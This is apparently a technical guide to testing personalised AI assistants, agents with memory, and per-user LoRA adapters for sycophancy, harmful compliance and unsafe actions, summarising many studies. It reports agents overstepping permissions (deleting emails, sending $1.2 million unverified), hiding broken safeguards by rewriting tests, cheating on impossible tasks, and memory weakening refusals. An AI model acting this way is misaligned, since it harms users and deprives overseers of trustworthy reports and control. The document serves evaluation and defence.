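*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with between 4 and 16 invented memories in the prompt. In 200 cases, the model had to leave out memories from another area of life, such as the user's schooling when the question was about health. In another 200, it had to answer objectively even though the memories included the user's beliefs or identity. The median failure rates were 53% for the first kind and 97.8% for the second. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%.

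These rates do not estimate how often real users get a bad answer. The researchers used a search program that kept rewriting the memories and questions until several models failed on them. They also ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any of the three answers failed. If every run has the same independent chance p of failing, the reported rate is

1 − (1 − p)³

A reported rate of 53% then corresponds to p = 22%, and a rate of 97.8% to p = 72%. If some cases are harder than others, the average rate per run lies between these values and the reported ones. A developer who wants to compare such a benchmark with a failure rate per answer needs the results of single runs.

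Two controls suggest that memory caused many of the failures. Randomly swapping memories between cases made irrelevant use of memory 2 to 12 times rarer, so these failures depended on which memory was paired with which question. Switching memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

A tester has to label each pair of memory and question, because the same memory can matter to one question and not to another. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers three labels, for memories that should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. A liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may be worth considering when the user orders a meal, but if the user is vegetarian, that must determine the order. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant updates a memory when it should. *Memadapter* (2026) points out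 that even a correct and relevant memory can lead to sycophancy, so removing false entries is not enough.

Some over-personalisation is hard to see in a single answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked 100 open questions on behalf of 50 invented people and listed the options that would have been useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of these options without a profile, but only 34.2% with one. The options it left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health. Shorter lists are not always worse, and people's judgements of how useful the answers were did not change in proportion. But a user can't notice a missing option, so a tester has to compare answers between accounts.

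Memory can also narrow creative work. The earlier version of *Recalling Too Well* found that 87% to 91% of creative outputs followed irrelevant preferences from memory, compared with 47% to 55% when the model received the full conversation.

Searching answers for mentions of the user would miss much of the sycophancy that stored information can cause. When Wang, Wu and colleagues told models to first consider whether the stored information was necessary, GPT-5.4-mini's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose to 100 out of 100. Its score for avoiding sycophancy rose only from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no information about the user.

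### Opinions that change during long sessions

A long session can also change what a model says about moral and political questions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and repeated the question. Some models spent up to ten rounds debating a moral dilemma or a safety question with another model, or reading its attempts to persuade them. Others read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did their own research online.

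After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed most often, in 27.2% of cases. Research changed at most 10.8% of positions. The models also did tasks in which choosing a tool implies an opinion, much as booking a vegan restaurant does. Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in 40.0% of debates, more often than its stated positions did. When another model tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4, its stated positions changed in the first few rounds, but its choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

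The experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users. It involved no stored user memory, and its safety questions were ones on which two models had already disagreed. A before-and-after comparison also counts answers that would have changed by chance. A tester can apply the design to an assistant with memory by replaying a user's long discussion of one subject, asking for both an opinion and a choice, and comparing the answers with those given after an equally long discussion of something else.

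### Requests that the assistant should refuse

Harmless memories can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Guo and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to five models without memory and with five memory systems, using the same general instructions each time. The histories in memory contained nothing harmful. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memory and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system.

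The paper reports increases of 15.8% to 243.7% over each model's own baseline. The smallest was in GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was in DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to "intent legitimation", meaning that an innocent fact about the user makes a harmful request look innocent too. Two findings fit this explanation. The effect was strongest when the memory and the request shared a theme, and systems with detailed memories usually did worse than systems with abstract ones.

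The rate of harmful answers also depended on the user. In a harder test with requests adapted to each of ten invented people, one model with memory gave harmful answers to 16% of requests for one person and 41% for another. Memory is only part of the reason, because the requests also differed between people. A tester can remove that difference by sending identical requests to every account, including a control account whose history is the same length but about an unrelated topic.

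### What an assistant loses without memory

A developer could avoid all these problems by switching memory off, but the answers would get worse in other ways. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 14,000 questions about sensitive subjects such as health, relationships and money. Half the scenarios came from Reddit posts, and models wrote the other half. Each model answered every question with and without ten facts about the person, including age, emotional state and history of self-harm. With these facts, the average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

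The score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and fit to the user's circumstances. An answer written without knowing about the user can hardly fit those circumstances, so part of the improvement comes from how the researchers defined safety. The improvement is still meaningful, because the same advice can be safe for one user and unsafe for another, as Kempermann and colleagues also found.

Giving the model information about the user does not guarantee a safe answer. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), models given the user's profile still performed too poorly on user-specific safety for real use. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2025) found that the safety of answers and performance on ordinary tasks varied with the user identity given to the model. Both studies used models that are now old.

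The benefits and harms are compatible because the experiments supplied different kinds of information and scored different outcomes. Wu and colleagues supplied facts that mattered to the question and scored whether the advice suited the person, while Bensal and colleagues supplied a mistaken belief and scored whether the assistant still answered correctly. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user has depression and trusts an unproven herbal remedy. It may respond more carefully when the user describes a bad week, but also be more likely to endorse the remedy. The same account would then do better than the no-memory baseline on one probe and worse on another. A single average could show no change, so a tester should report the outcomes separately.

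Pulipaka and colleagues measured the effect of making a system stricter about which memories it retrieves. At the strictest setting, irrelevant use of memory fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed a stored fact rose from 20% to 97%, which a developer would have missed by measuring only irrelevant use and sycophancy.

An assistant without memory can get some of the benefits of memory by asking the user questions. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which facts to request from the user. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety scores by up to 31.6%. Developers can therefore compare an assistant that has memory with one that asks questions, as well as with one that knows nothing about the user.

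*MemUse* (2026) provides a useful design for measuring the benefits of memory in everyday use. Forty people talked to an AI diary companion over four months, and the system randomly assigned each of 1,872 sessions to one of seven memory settings. Users then rated their satisfaction. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but people may also be satisfied with an assistant that flatters them, so these ratings cannot replace the probes for sycophancy.

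### Which probes to include

The table lists nine families of probes, each with a baseline and a control that helps show why memory changed the answer. Testers can use any of them on snapshots of real accounts, even where the original experiment used invented memories.

Spreading the earlier plan's 29 probes per account over all nine families would leave about three per family. A variant that fails 10% of the probes in one family would then pass all three 73% of the time. Using 29 probes for every family takes 261 per account, or 78,300 runs for 300 accounts. The irrelevant-text condition adds far fewer runs because it doesn't depend on the user. Running each of the 261 probes ten times at each of three lengths takes 7,830 runs.

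| Probe family | Baseline | Control | Finding that justifies it | Source of the histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice where the user is in the wrong | No memory | Irrelevant text of equal length; the personalisation instruction with an empty profile | Agreement rose by 16 to 45 points with a profile in three of five models (Jain and colleagues) | Real conversations; a model condensed them into profiles |
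| Question on which the user holds a mistaken belief | No memory; full conversation | Histories in which the user is right or admits the mistake | GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions rose from 6.1% to as much as 41.0% (Bensal and colleagues) | Written by models |
| Explanation of a political topic | No memory | Accounts that do not reveal the user's views | Answers matched the user's views more closely when the model had inferred them (Jain and colleagues) | Real conversations |
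| Comparison of two options, one of which the user prefers | No memory | The same profile with the preference reversed | 94.8% of answers switched sides (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | Profiles from Reddit or models |
| Question to which the memories are irrelevant | No memory | Memories swapped between accounts | Swapping made failures 2 to 12 times rarer (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Written by models, checked by researchers |
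| Opinion and matching choice after a long discussion | The answer before the discussion | A discussion of equal length on another subject | GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of debates (Geng and colleagues) | Conversations between models; no user memory |
| Request that the assistant should refuse | No memory | A harmless history on an unrelated theme | GPT-4o's harmful answers rose from 14.5% to at least 24.5% (Guo and colleagues) | Invented people and dialogues |
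| Advice whose safety depends on the user's circumstances | No memory; an assistant that asks questions first | The profile of a user in different circumstances | Safety scores rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5 (Wu and colleagues) | Half from Reddit posts, half written by models |
| Question that needs a stored fact | No memory | The same memory without that fact | Strict retrieval raised failures from 20% to 97% (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Written by models, checked by researchers |

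## Testing the actions of agents that keep notes

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails, editing files or making payments. In February 2026, an email agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The owner had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when its context was condensed, according to *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026).

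Agents need their own tests because many of them write their own memory and can act on errors in it. When memory makes a chat assistant sycophantic, the user can at least read the resulting answer. An agent may act before anyone sees the error, as when the file-based agents tested by Al-Tawaha and colleagues exposed credentials.

### Two ways to overgeneralise

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, study harm from memories that agents form in ordinary, harmless sessions. They describe each memory by its scope, meaning the situations to which it applies:

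- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure learned from the history H is appropriate.
- sc(m) is the set of situations that the memory m covers as written.
- sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which the agent π acts on the memory.

*Write-time overgeneralisation* happens when the agent writes a note broader than the history justifies, so sc(m) contains situations outside sc(H). *Read-time overgeneralisation* happens when the agent acts on a memory in a situation outside both sc(m) and sc(H).

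Suppose a user tells an agent to delete temporary files without asking, and acting without asking would be harmful in any other task. The agent could write the full note, "act without asking when deleting temporary files", or shorten it to "act without asking". If 30% of later tasks are of other kinds, an agent that follows its notes exactly does harm in 30% of tasks with the short note and in none with the full one. Leaving out the condition is a write-time error. If the agent has the full note and still makes a payment without asking, that is a read-time error, which better notes would not have prevented.

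A raw transcript has the same scope as the history, so an agent can overgeneralise from it only when reading it. With a note, the agent can overgeneralise when writing it or when reading it, and either error can cause harm.

### Permission notes from small chores

Liang and colleagues gave agents 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a message such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The researchers used six versions of this objection. After finishing the chore, the agent wrote a note.

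In a new session, the agent received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes. In 200 scenarios, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. An action counted as unsafe if the agent skipped the necessary step. The task instructions still included a warning to be careful with irreversible actions.

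Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of runs. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the scenarios. In one case, Sonnet deleted some benchmark results and noted that the user did not want to confirm actions. In all ten runs with this note, it applied a payment configuration that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account, which it never did without the note.

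The notes made agents skip even the optional checks, which would not have interrupted anybody, so the agents were not only obeying "you don't need to keep asking me", even if that could be read as a standing permission. Agents also generalised from a clearly limited request. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to that task. These notes raised Sonnet's rate of unsafe actions to between 51% and 72%.

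### Requests for kindness and for rigour

In the second experiment, some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness instead of advice. Others described a setback caused by lenient feedback and complained about being reassured instead of corrected. The agents wrote notes about these conversations and later judged unrelated work submitted by the same users.

| Later judgement | Notes from requests for | Model | Without memory | With notes |
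|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an error in the user's mathematics | Kindness | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Missed a fallacy in the user's argument | Kindness | Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Preferred the user's weaker poem | Kindness | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Found a flaw in the user's sound argument | Rigour | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Preferred the user's stronger poem | Rigour | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

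Kindness notes affected the choice of poem much more than the detection of mathematical errors, perhaps because poems leave more room for taste. The effect of rigour notes on arguments is harder to dismiss, because two models used as judges had rated all 40 arguments sound. Rigour notes also made all five Claude models in the study grade strong olympiad proofs more harshly, by up to about a fifth of a grade on a four-grade scale.

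A tester has to count undeserved praise and undeserved criticism separately, because the two can cancel out in the average grade. If some users have asked for kindness and others for rigour, the average may stay the same while both groups get worse judgements.

### Notes from legitimate test repairs

A software test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected value. In the third experiment, developers had deliberately changed a function, but its test still checked for the old behaviour. The agent could not edit the function, so the right repair was to update the test. Agents did ten such repairs and kept notes, which often included a general procedure for updating failing tests.

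Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 cases, where the test was correct and the code contained a broken safeguard. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. In one case, a permission check gave unknown roles administrator rights. Agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of the 15 runs without memory.

When agents hid a fault, they usually rewrote the test's expected value to match the faulty output (79% of altered tests across all cases). In another 20%, they changed the test's input so that the fault no longer appeared. No Claude model deleted the test in these runs, so a search for missing tests would have found nothing. The researchers instead ran the final test against the faulty code to see whether it still failed.

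They also used *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set of these tasks. On 348 tasks from the same set, ten legitimate repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. The instructions prohibited changing the tests. In one run, Sonnet 5 cited its notes, dismissed that instruction as boilerplate and deleted the contradictory check.

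The table compares five Claude models. The first two columns of results give the rates with no memory, with a raw transcript, and with the agent's own notes.

| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday scenarios | Hid a broken safeguard | Change in cheating on ImpossibleBench with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | <1% / 34% / 79% | 11% / 45% / 78% | +4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% / 14% / 39% | 3% / 1% / 82% | +16 points |
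| Opus 4.7 | 1% / 23% / 58% | 12% / 9% / 77% | +19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% / 17% / 16% | 5% / 1% / 41% | +45 points |
| Fable 5 | 1% / 3% / 5% | 0% / 0% / 5% | +1 point |

Fable 5's low rates are partly due to the scoring. On ImpossibleBench, runs that reached the limit of 300 messages were counted as not cheating. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%. In the safeguard test, its safety classifier stopped 39% of the runs with notes, and these were counted as harmless.

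### Lessons for testers

A developer has to repeat all the tests for each release, because a pass on one release does not carry over to the next. On ImpossibleBench, notes increased cheating more in the newer versions of Sonnet and Opus than in the older version of each, including when only finished runs are counted. But Opus 4.8 took far fewer unsafe actions than Opus 4.7 and hid fewer broken safeguards, so the newer model is not worse in general.

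A tester also cannot approve a note just because it reads as fairly narrow. A model compared 599 permission notes with the users' instructions on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to permission for anything, and rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction. Notes at the middle level or below still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for notes at the broadest level. This is not clear evidence of read-time errors, because a note at the middle level can still be broader than the original instruction.

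The results for GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. Only 15% of its permission notes contained a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Its notes still increased unsafe actions in all four sets of scenarios. With the notes, it hid broken safeguards 96% of the time, up from 36%.

The form of the memory also affects the results, so the tester should use whatever form the product stores. In the safeguard cases, Sonnet 5's own notes led it to hide 82% of the faults, but a test with raw transcripts would have found almost no problem. When agents had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, however, transcripts did as much harm as notes for three of the five Claude models.

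The number of separately formed memories also limits what a test can show. The safeguard results for each model at each session count come from six notes, with 100 runs per note. If runs that share a note have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 600 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Having so few notes may explain why Opus 4.8's rate rose from 8% after five sessions to 41% after ten, then fell to 18% after fifteen.

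These experiments show that harmless sessions can lead to harmful actions, but they don't measure how often this happens to real users. Five of the six models come from Anthropic, and the researchers designed the autonomy and safeguard scenarios to provoke the failure. The histories were short, and the system loaded each memory automatically instead of retrieving it from a large store.

### Measuring what agents save and how they use it

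In real products, an agent also decides whether to save something. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this decision and its consequences separately. Its Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark contains 1,600 tasks, made from 100 claims in 16 variants each.

In a first chat of five messages, the user makes a doubtful claim, for example that the right way to deal with a cluttered room is to catalogue everything and discard nothing. The software then clears the conversation and keeps only what the agent saved. In a second chat, the user asks three neutral questions, starting here with a request for a short guide to tidying.

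Software tests whether the agent saved the claim by comparing its saved files with a clean copy and checking whether they contain the claim. A judge tests later use by scoring how much each answer endorses the claim, relies on it, presents it as fact and exaggerates it. A chat fails on a measure if any of its three answers crosses a threshold. The downstream failure rate is the share of chats that fail, averaged over the four measures.

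In the current version of the study, which covers sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, this rate was 35.6% when the claim stayed in the first chat and 68.1% when the agent saved it. In an earlier version with twelve models, the rates were 45.0% and 71.9%.

Saving may not account for the entire 32.5-point difference. A claim the agent did not save cannot reach the second chat, so the 35.6% must come from models that take the same view on their own, or from the judge's errors. A model that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. Comparing only runs on the same task reduces the difference to 28.4 points, but those runs still involve different models. A tester can measure the effect of saving directly by deleting the saved claim from a copy of the memory and repeating the second chat.

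Whether an agent saves a claim and whether it later acts on that claim also depend on different factors. OpenClaw saved 7% of claims that the user presented as opinions, compared with 77% of claims presented as procedures. When the user repeated a claim or spread it over several messages, agents saved it about as often, but later failures rose by a few points.

Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Across the latest models of four families, the failure rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one. If agents saved 20% of claims, the overall rate would be 21.6%, which would hide the 40.8% rate among users whose agents had saved a claim.

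### Finding the stage that failed

A tester can check whether an agent's error comes from its notes by correcting the notes and repeating the task. Cerruti and colleagues had one model summarise a changing set of permissions and another act on the summary. When the summary wrongly allowed an action, the second model carried it out in 99.0% of trials. Given a correct summary instead, it carried out the action in one of 390 trials.

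Almost all of these errors therefore came from writing the memories. But Cerruti and colleagues chose acting models that made no mistakes with correct memories, so their test could hardly have found errors in reading them. The harm from raw transcripts in Liang and colleagues' experiments shows that reading errors also occur.

How the agent updates its memory matters too. Only 0.8% of the requests that should have been blocked went through when the writing model saw the whole history at once and stored structured records, compared with 27.7% when it updated the records after each part of the history. A test that summarises a finished history in one step could miss most of these failures.

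The tester should also record when the agent saves nothing. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether agents turn other people's statements into instructions or facts from the user. One of their 49 combinations of model and memory system never did so, but only because it stored none of the 350 statements. For questions with a known answer, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) attributes an error to writing to memory if the answer is missing from memory, and to reading from memory if the answer is there but the agent misses it.

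### A two-stage test

The first stage forms the memory in harmless sessions, and the second tests the agent on tasks outside that memory's proper scope.

1. **Define the scope.** Before the test, write down what the user will permit or request, and in which situations it should apply.
2. **Run the sessions live.** Start with an empty account and let the agent do the tasks and write its own notes, at the same intervals as in the real product. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested agents on tools that had changed without warning. After doing an earlier task themselves, agents succeeded 46% of the time. With a history written by the researchers that included a step to check the result, they succeeded 88% of the time, because they copied the check.
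3. **Take snapshots at several points.** Save the notes and the transcript after 1, 5, 10 and 15 sessions, for example, and continue longer where possible. In one scenario in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60.
4. **Start a new session.** Remove the old conversation, load a snapshot and restore it after every probe. Use simulated tools so that mistakes do no damage.
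5. **Probe inside and outside the scope.** An agent with permission to delete temporary files should still do so without asking, but it should ask before changing a payment. Without the first kind of probe, an agent that ignores its memory would pass. In *StateWise* (2026), deleting a faulty record helped only modestly, and task completion was 45.3%, compared with 80.7% with the correct record.
6. **Change only the memory.** Run each probe with no memory, the agent's own notes, the transcript and a corrected note that states the proper scope.
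7. **Score the actions.** Check the log for whether the agent asked or verified before acting, and inspect the final state. An agent's report that it has finished is not evidence of success. In the tests by Xu and colleagues with complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with such a report.

Comparing the four conditions shows where to look for the fault, provided that the tester repeats the runs enough to rule out chance:

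| Result on a probe outside the scope | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|
| Fails even without memory | The released model |
| Fails with its own notes, passes with the corrected note | Writing |
| Passes without memory, fails with the corrected note | Reading |
| Passes without memory, fails only with the transcript | Reading, but only matters if the product stores transcripts |

For the assistant with 1,000,000 users, a tester could form 300 memories independently and run 29 probes outside the scope on each. With three memory conditions, this takes 26,100 runs. Running each probe 100 times without memory adds 2,900, for a total of 29,000 before counting the probes inside the scope. If the sessions are scripted, the result shows how the agent handles the scripted situations. To estimate how many of the 1,000,000 users are affected, the tester has to run the second stage on snapshots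 from a random sample of real accounts.

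## Testing personal adapters

When an agent acts on a badly written note, a tester can correct the note and repeat the task. A personal adapter contains only numbers, so the tester has to judge it by the model's answers. With 1,000,000 adapters, the developer also needs a test that uses little enough compute to run on every one.

### How an adapter changes the model

The usual kind of adapter uses *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

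W′ = W + sBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the adapter's rank. The fixed factor s scales the adapter's effect. Training changes only the weights in B and A. With r = 8, there are 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 of these, or 0.4% as many as in W.

An adapter usually covers many matrices. Sixty-four matrices of this size need 4.19 million extra weights. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) used private adapters of the same size for comparison. At two bytes per weight, one user's adapter takes up 8.4 megabytes, and adapters for 1,000,000 users take up 8.4 terabytes.

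### Three ways to produce adapters for many users

The simplest way to personalize a model is to train a separate adapter for each user. The tester then has a complete adapter file for each user. However, storage and training costs grow with the number of users, and users with short histories provide little training data.

A second way is to build each user's adapter from shared pieces. The system that Sui and colleagues propose uses the user's history to select a set of candidate pieces, and uses each new question to determine how to mix them. It trains only eight numbers for each user.

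The third way is to merge existing adapters and then adapt the result. *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups users by their histories and trains one adapter on the most active user in each group. For a new user, the system finds the two most similar of these "anchor" users and averages their adapters, weighted by similarity. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can then train a very small extra adapter on the new user's data.

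Sharing makes some faults easier to find, because there are fewer parts to test. Suppose a developer has 50 anchor adapters and each user receives two, with all 50 used equally often. One faulty anchor then affects 4% of users, or 40,000 people, and the developer can test all 50 thoroughly. But like colleagues who share a team adapter, users who share an anchor are not independent in a sample, and retraining an anchor changes the model for everyone who has it.

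Testing each adapter separately is not enough, because adapters that pass on their own can fail in combination. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which presents a method for screening uploaded adapters, leaves this case outside its scope. If the system mixes adapters differently depending on the question, no user has a single finished adapter to test. The tester has to send the probes through the whole system, including the software that selects and mixes the adapters.

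### How harmless training data can weaken safety

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, 2023) reported that further training on ordinary, harmless data could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Later studies found that the size and even the direction of this effect depend on the model, the data and the training procedure.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 357 models. The researchers translated 1,000 harmless questions and answers from English into eight other languages and trained LoRA adapters for six small models on each version. They then sent each model 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language. The table shows the share of requests that three of the models complied with before and after training.

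| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
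| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After training in Hindi, Llama complied with more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi. Qwen's lower compliance with harmful requests may not be an improvement, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests, a sign that training had damaged the model. These results are for a scaling factor of s = 8. With s = 2, Gemma's compliance in English rose only to between 36.8% and 44.8%.

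Testing only in English can miss the problem. After training in Portuguese, the larger Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, but non-English training generally made it comply with fewer in English. Testing only in the user's own language can also miss the problem. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) trained a model on harmless English, Korean and Chinese text. A safety classifier, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, flagged 17.9% of the trained model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, but found no clear change in English. The Korean rate rose by about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

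The amount of training also affects safety. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on the same tasks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to trick into harmful answers. After 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, they differed sharply, and models trained the ordinary way, on example answers, were among the easiest to trick. The students in the experiment by Jain and colleagues produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation in two weeks. At that pace, a user would pass 200,000 in about 12 weeks, so a developer who tests only new users' adapters could miss the effect of longer training.

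Repeating the same training can change the result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models on two harmless datasets. They ran each training procedure five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of harmful requests and the model from another complied with 82%. Part of this gap comes from randomness in the answers, but a test result still applies only to the adapter that was tested, not to the next one trained on the same user's data.

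Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers in the training data with the model's own. The resulting model complied with harmful requests much less often. If this holds for personal data, an adapter trained on a user's emails may weaken safety more than one trained on the assistant's past replies.

Not every study found a loss of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that safety usually worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. Its two largest models, each with 8 billion weights, ended about as safe as they started. *CSULoRA* (2026) found that the effect of harmless data varied across datasets and settings. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell, which they attribute to safeguards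 OpenAI had added.

### What researchers have not measured

No published study appears to have measured safety across a large population of adapters trained on real users' data. Research on personal adapters measures whether they suit the user. For example, Li and colleagues tested 100 users on each task and scored the accuracy of movie tags and the similarity of generated headlines to real ones. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) states that agreement between its evaluator and human judges does not establish safety in high-stakes domains.

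The closest evidence comes from *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), which trained a separate reward model for each person. A reward model scores answers instead of writing them. On two datasets, the individual models predicted people's preferences better but lost much of their ability to recognise safe answers and sound reasoning. On a third, where preferences differed little between people, both abilities stayed about the same.

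The other studies can partly substitute for the missing one. Repeated training with different seeds shows how much adapters would vary even if every user had the same data. Training on different datasets or languages shows that the data can make a model more or less safe. But the 357 models of Hawkins and colleagues come from one set of 1,000 examples in nine languages, not from 357 people's data. Such studies can help a developer choose probes, but they can't show whether 0.1% or 10% of users would receive a bad adapter. The developer has to measure that on the adapters it has trained.

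### A cheap check for all adapters and a deep test for some

Some companies already check every customised model automatically. According to Microsoft, its Azure cloud service evaluates each one for harmful answers after training and before customers can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists fine-tuned models among those that the company tests. A developer of personal adapters could use such a check as the first of two levels:

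1. **Check the file.** Confirm that the developer trained the adapter for the exact version of the shared model in use, and that it changes the weights by a meaningful amount.
2. **Run a short test on every adapter.** Send each one the same harmful requests in several languages, along with some harmless ones, and let a classifier score the answers.
3. **Act on the flagged adapters.** Give these users the shared model without an adapter until a longer test has cleared theirs.
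4. **Test a random sample in depth.** Draw adapters from both the flagged group and the group that passed, run the full set of probes, and have people check some of the scores.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) applied these two checks to 80 randomly chosen public adapters, and only six passed. Most of those that loaded had been trained for a different version of the model. Another adapter, from a smaller set, barely changed the weights, so testing it would only have tested the shared model again. A developer that trains all its own adapters should have fewer mismatches, but if it replaces the shared model, none of its old adapters will match the new one.

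In the second step, the harmless requests help show whether the classifier is reacting to harm or to a change in style. Native Korean speakers confirmed the rise that Nikkumbh and colleagues had measured, but found it only about 40% to 75% as large. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the trained model's Korean answers to harmless prompts. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the classifier labelled many of these answers unsafe. The check should therefore also count answers that make no sense.

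Now suppose that 1% of the 1,000,000 adapters are bad, and that the check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad adapters | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Good adapters | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The check reduces the share of bad adapters in use from 1% to about 0.05% (500 of 980,600). More than half of the flagged adapters are good, so permanently removing all of them would leave 9,900 users without a working adapter. Running 29 probes on each flagged adapter would take about 563,000 runs.

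Retraining the flagged adapters until they pass would let more bad ones through. If all 9,500 were still bad after retraining and the check again missed 5%, another 475 would pass, nearly doubling the number of bad adapters in use. An adapter that has failed once should therefore have to pass the deep test.

Testing only the flagged adapters doesn't show how many bad ones the check misses. If the check catches only half of the bad adapters, 5,000 remain in use, or about 0.5% of those that passed. A random sample of 300 passed adapters would then have a 22% chance of containing no bad ones. Even if the check works as assumed, the developer needs a large sample to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of passed adapters are bad. With a random sample of about 20,700, of which at most 13 can be bad, the developer has roughly an 82% chance of showing this.

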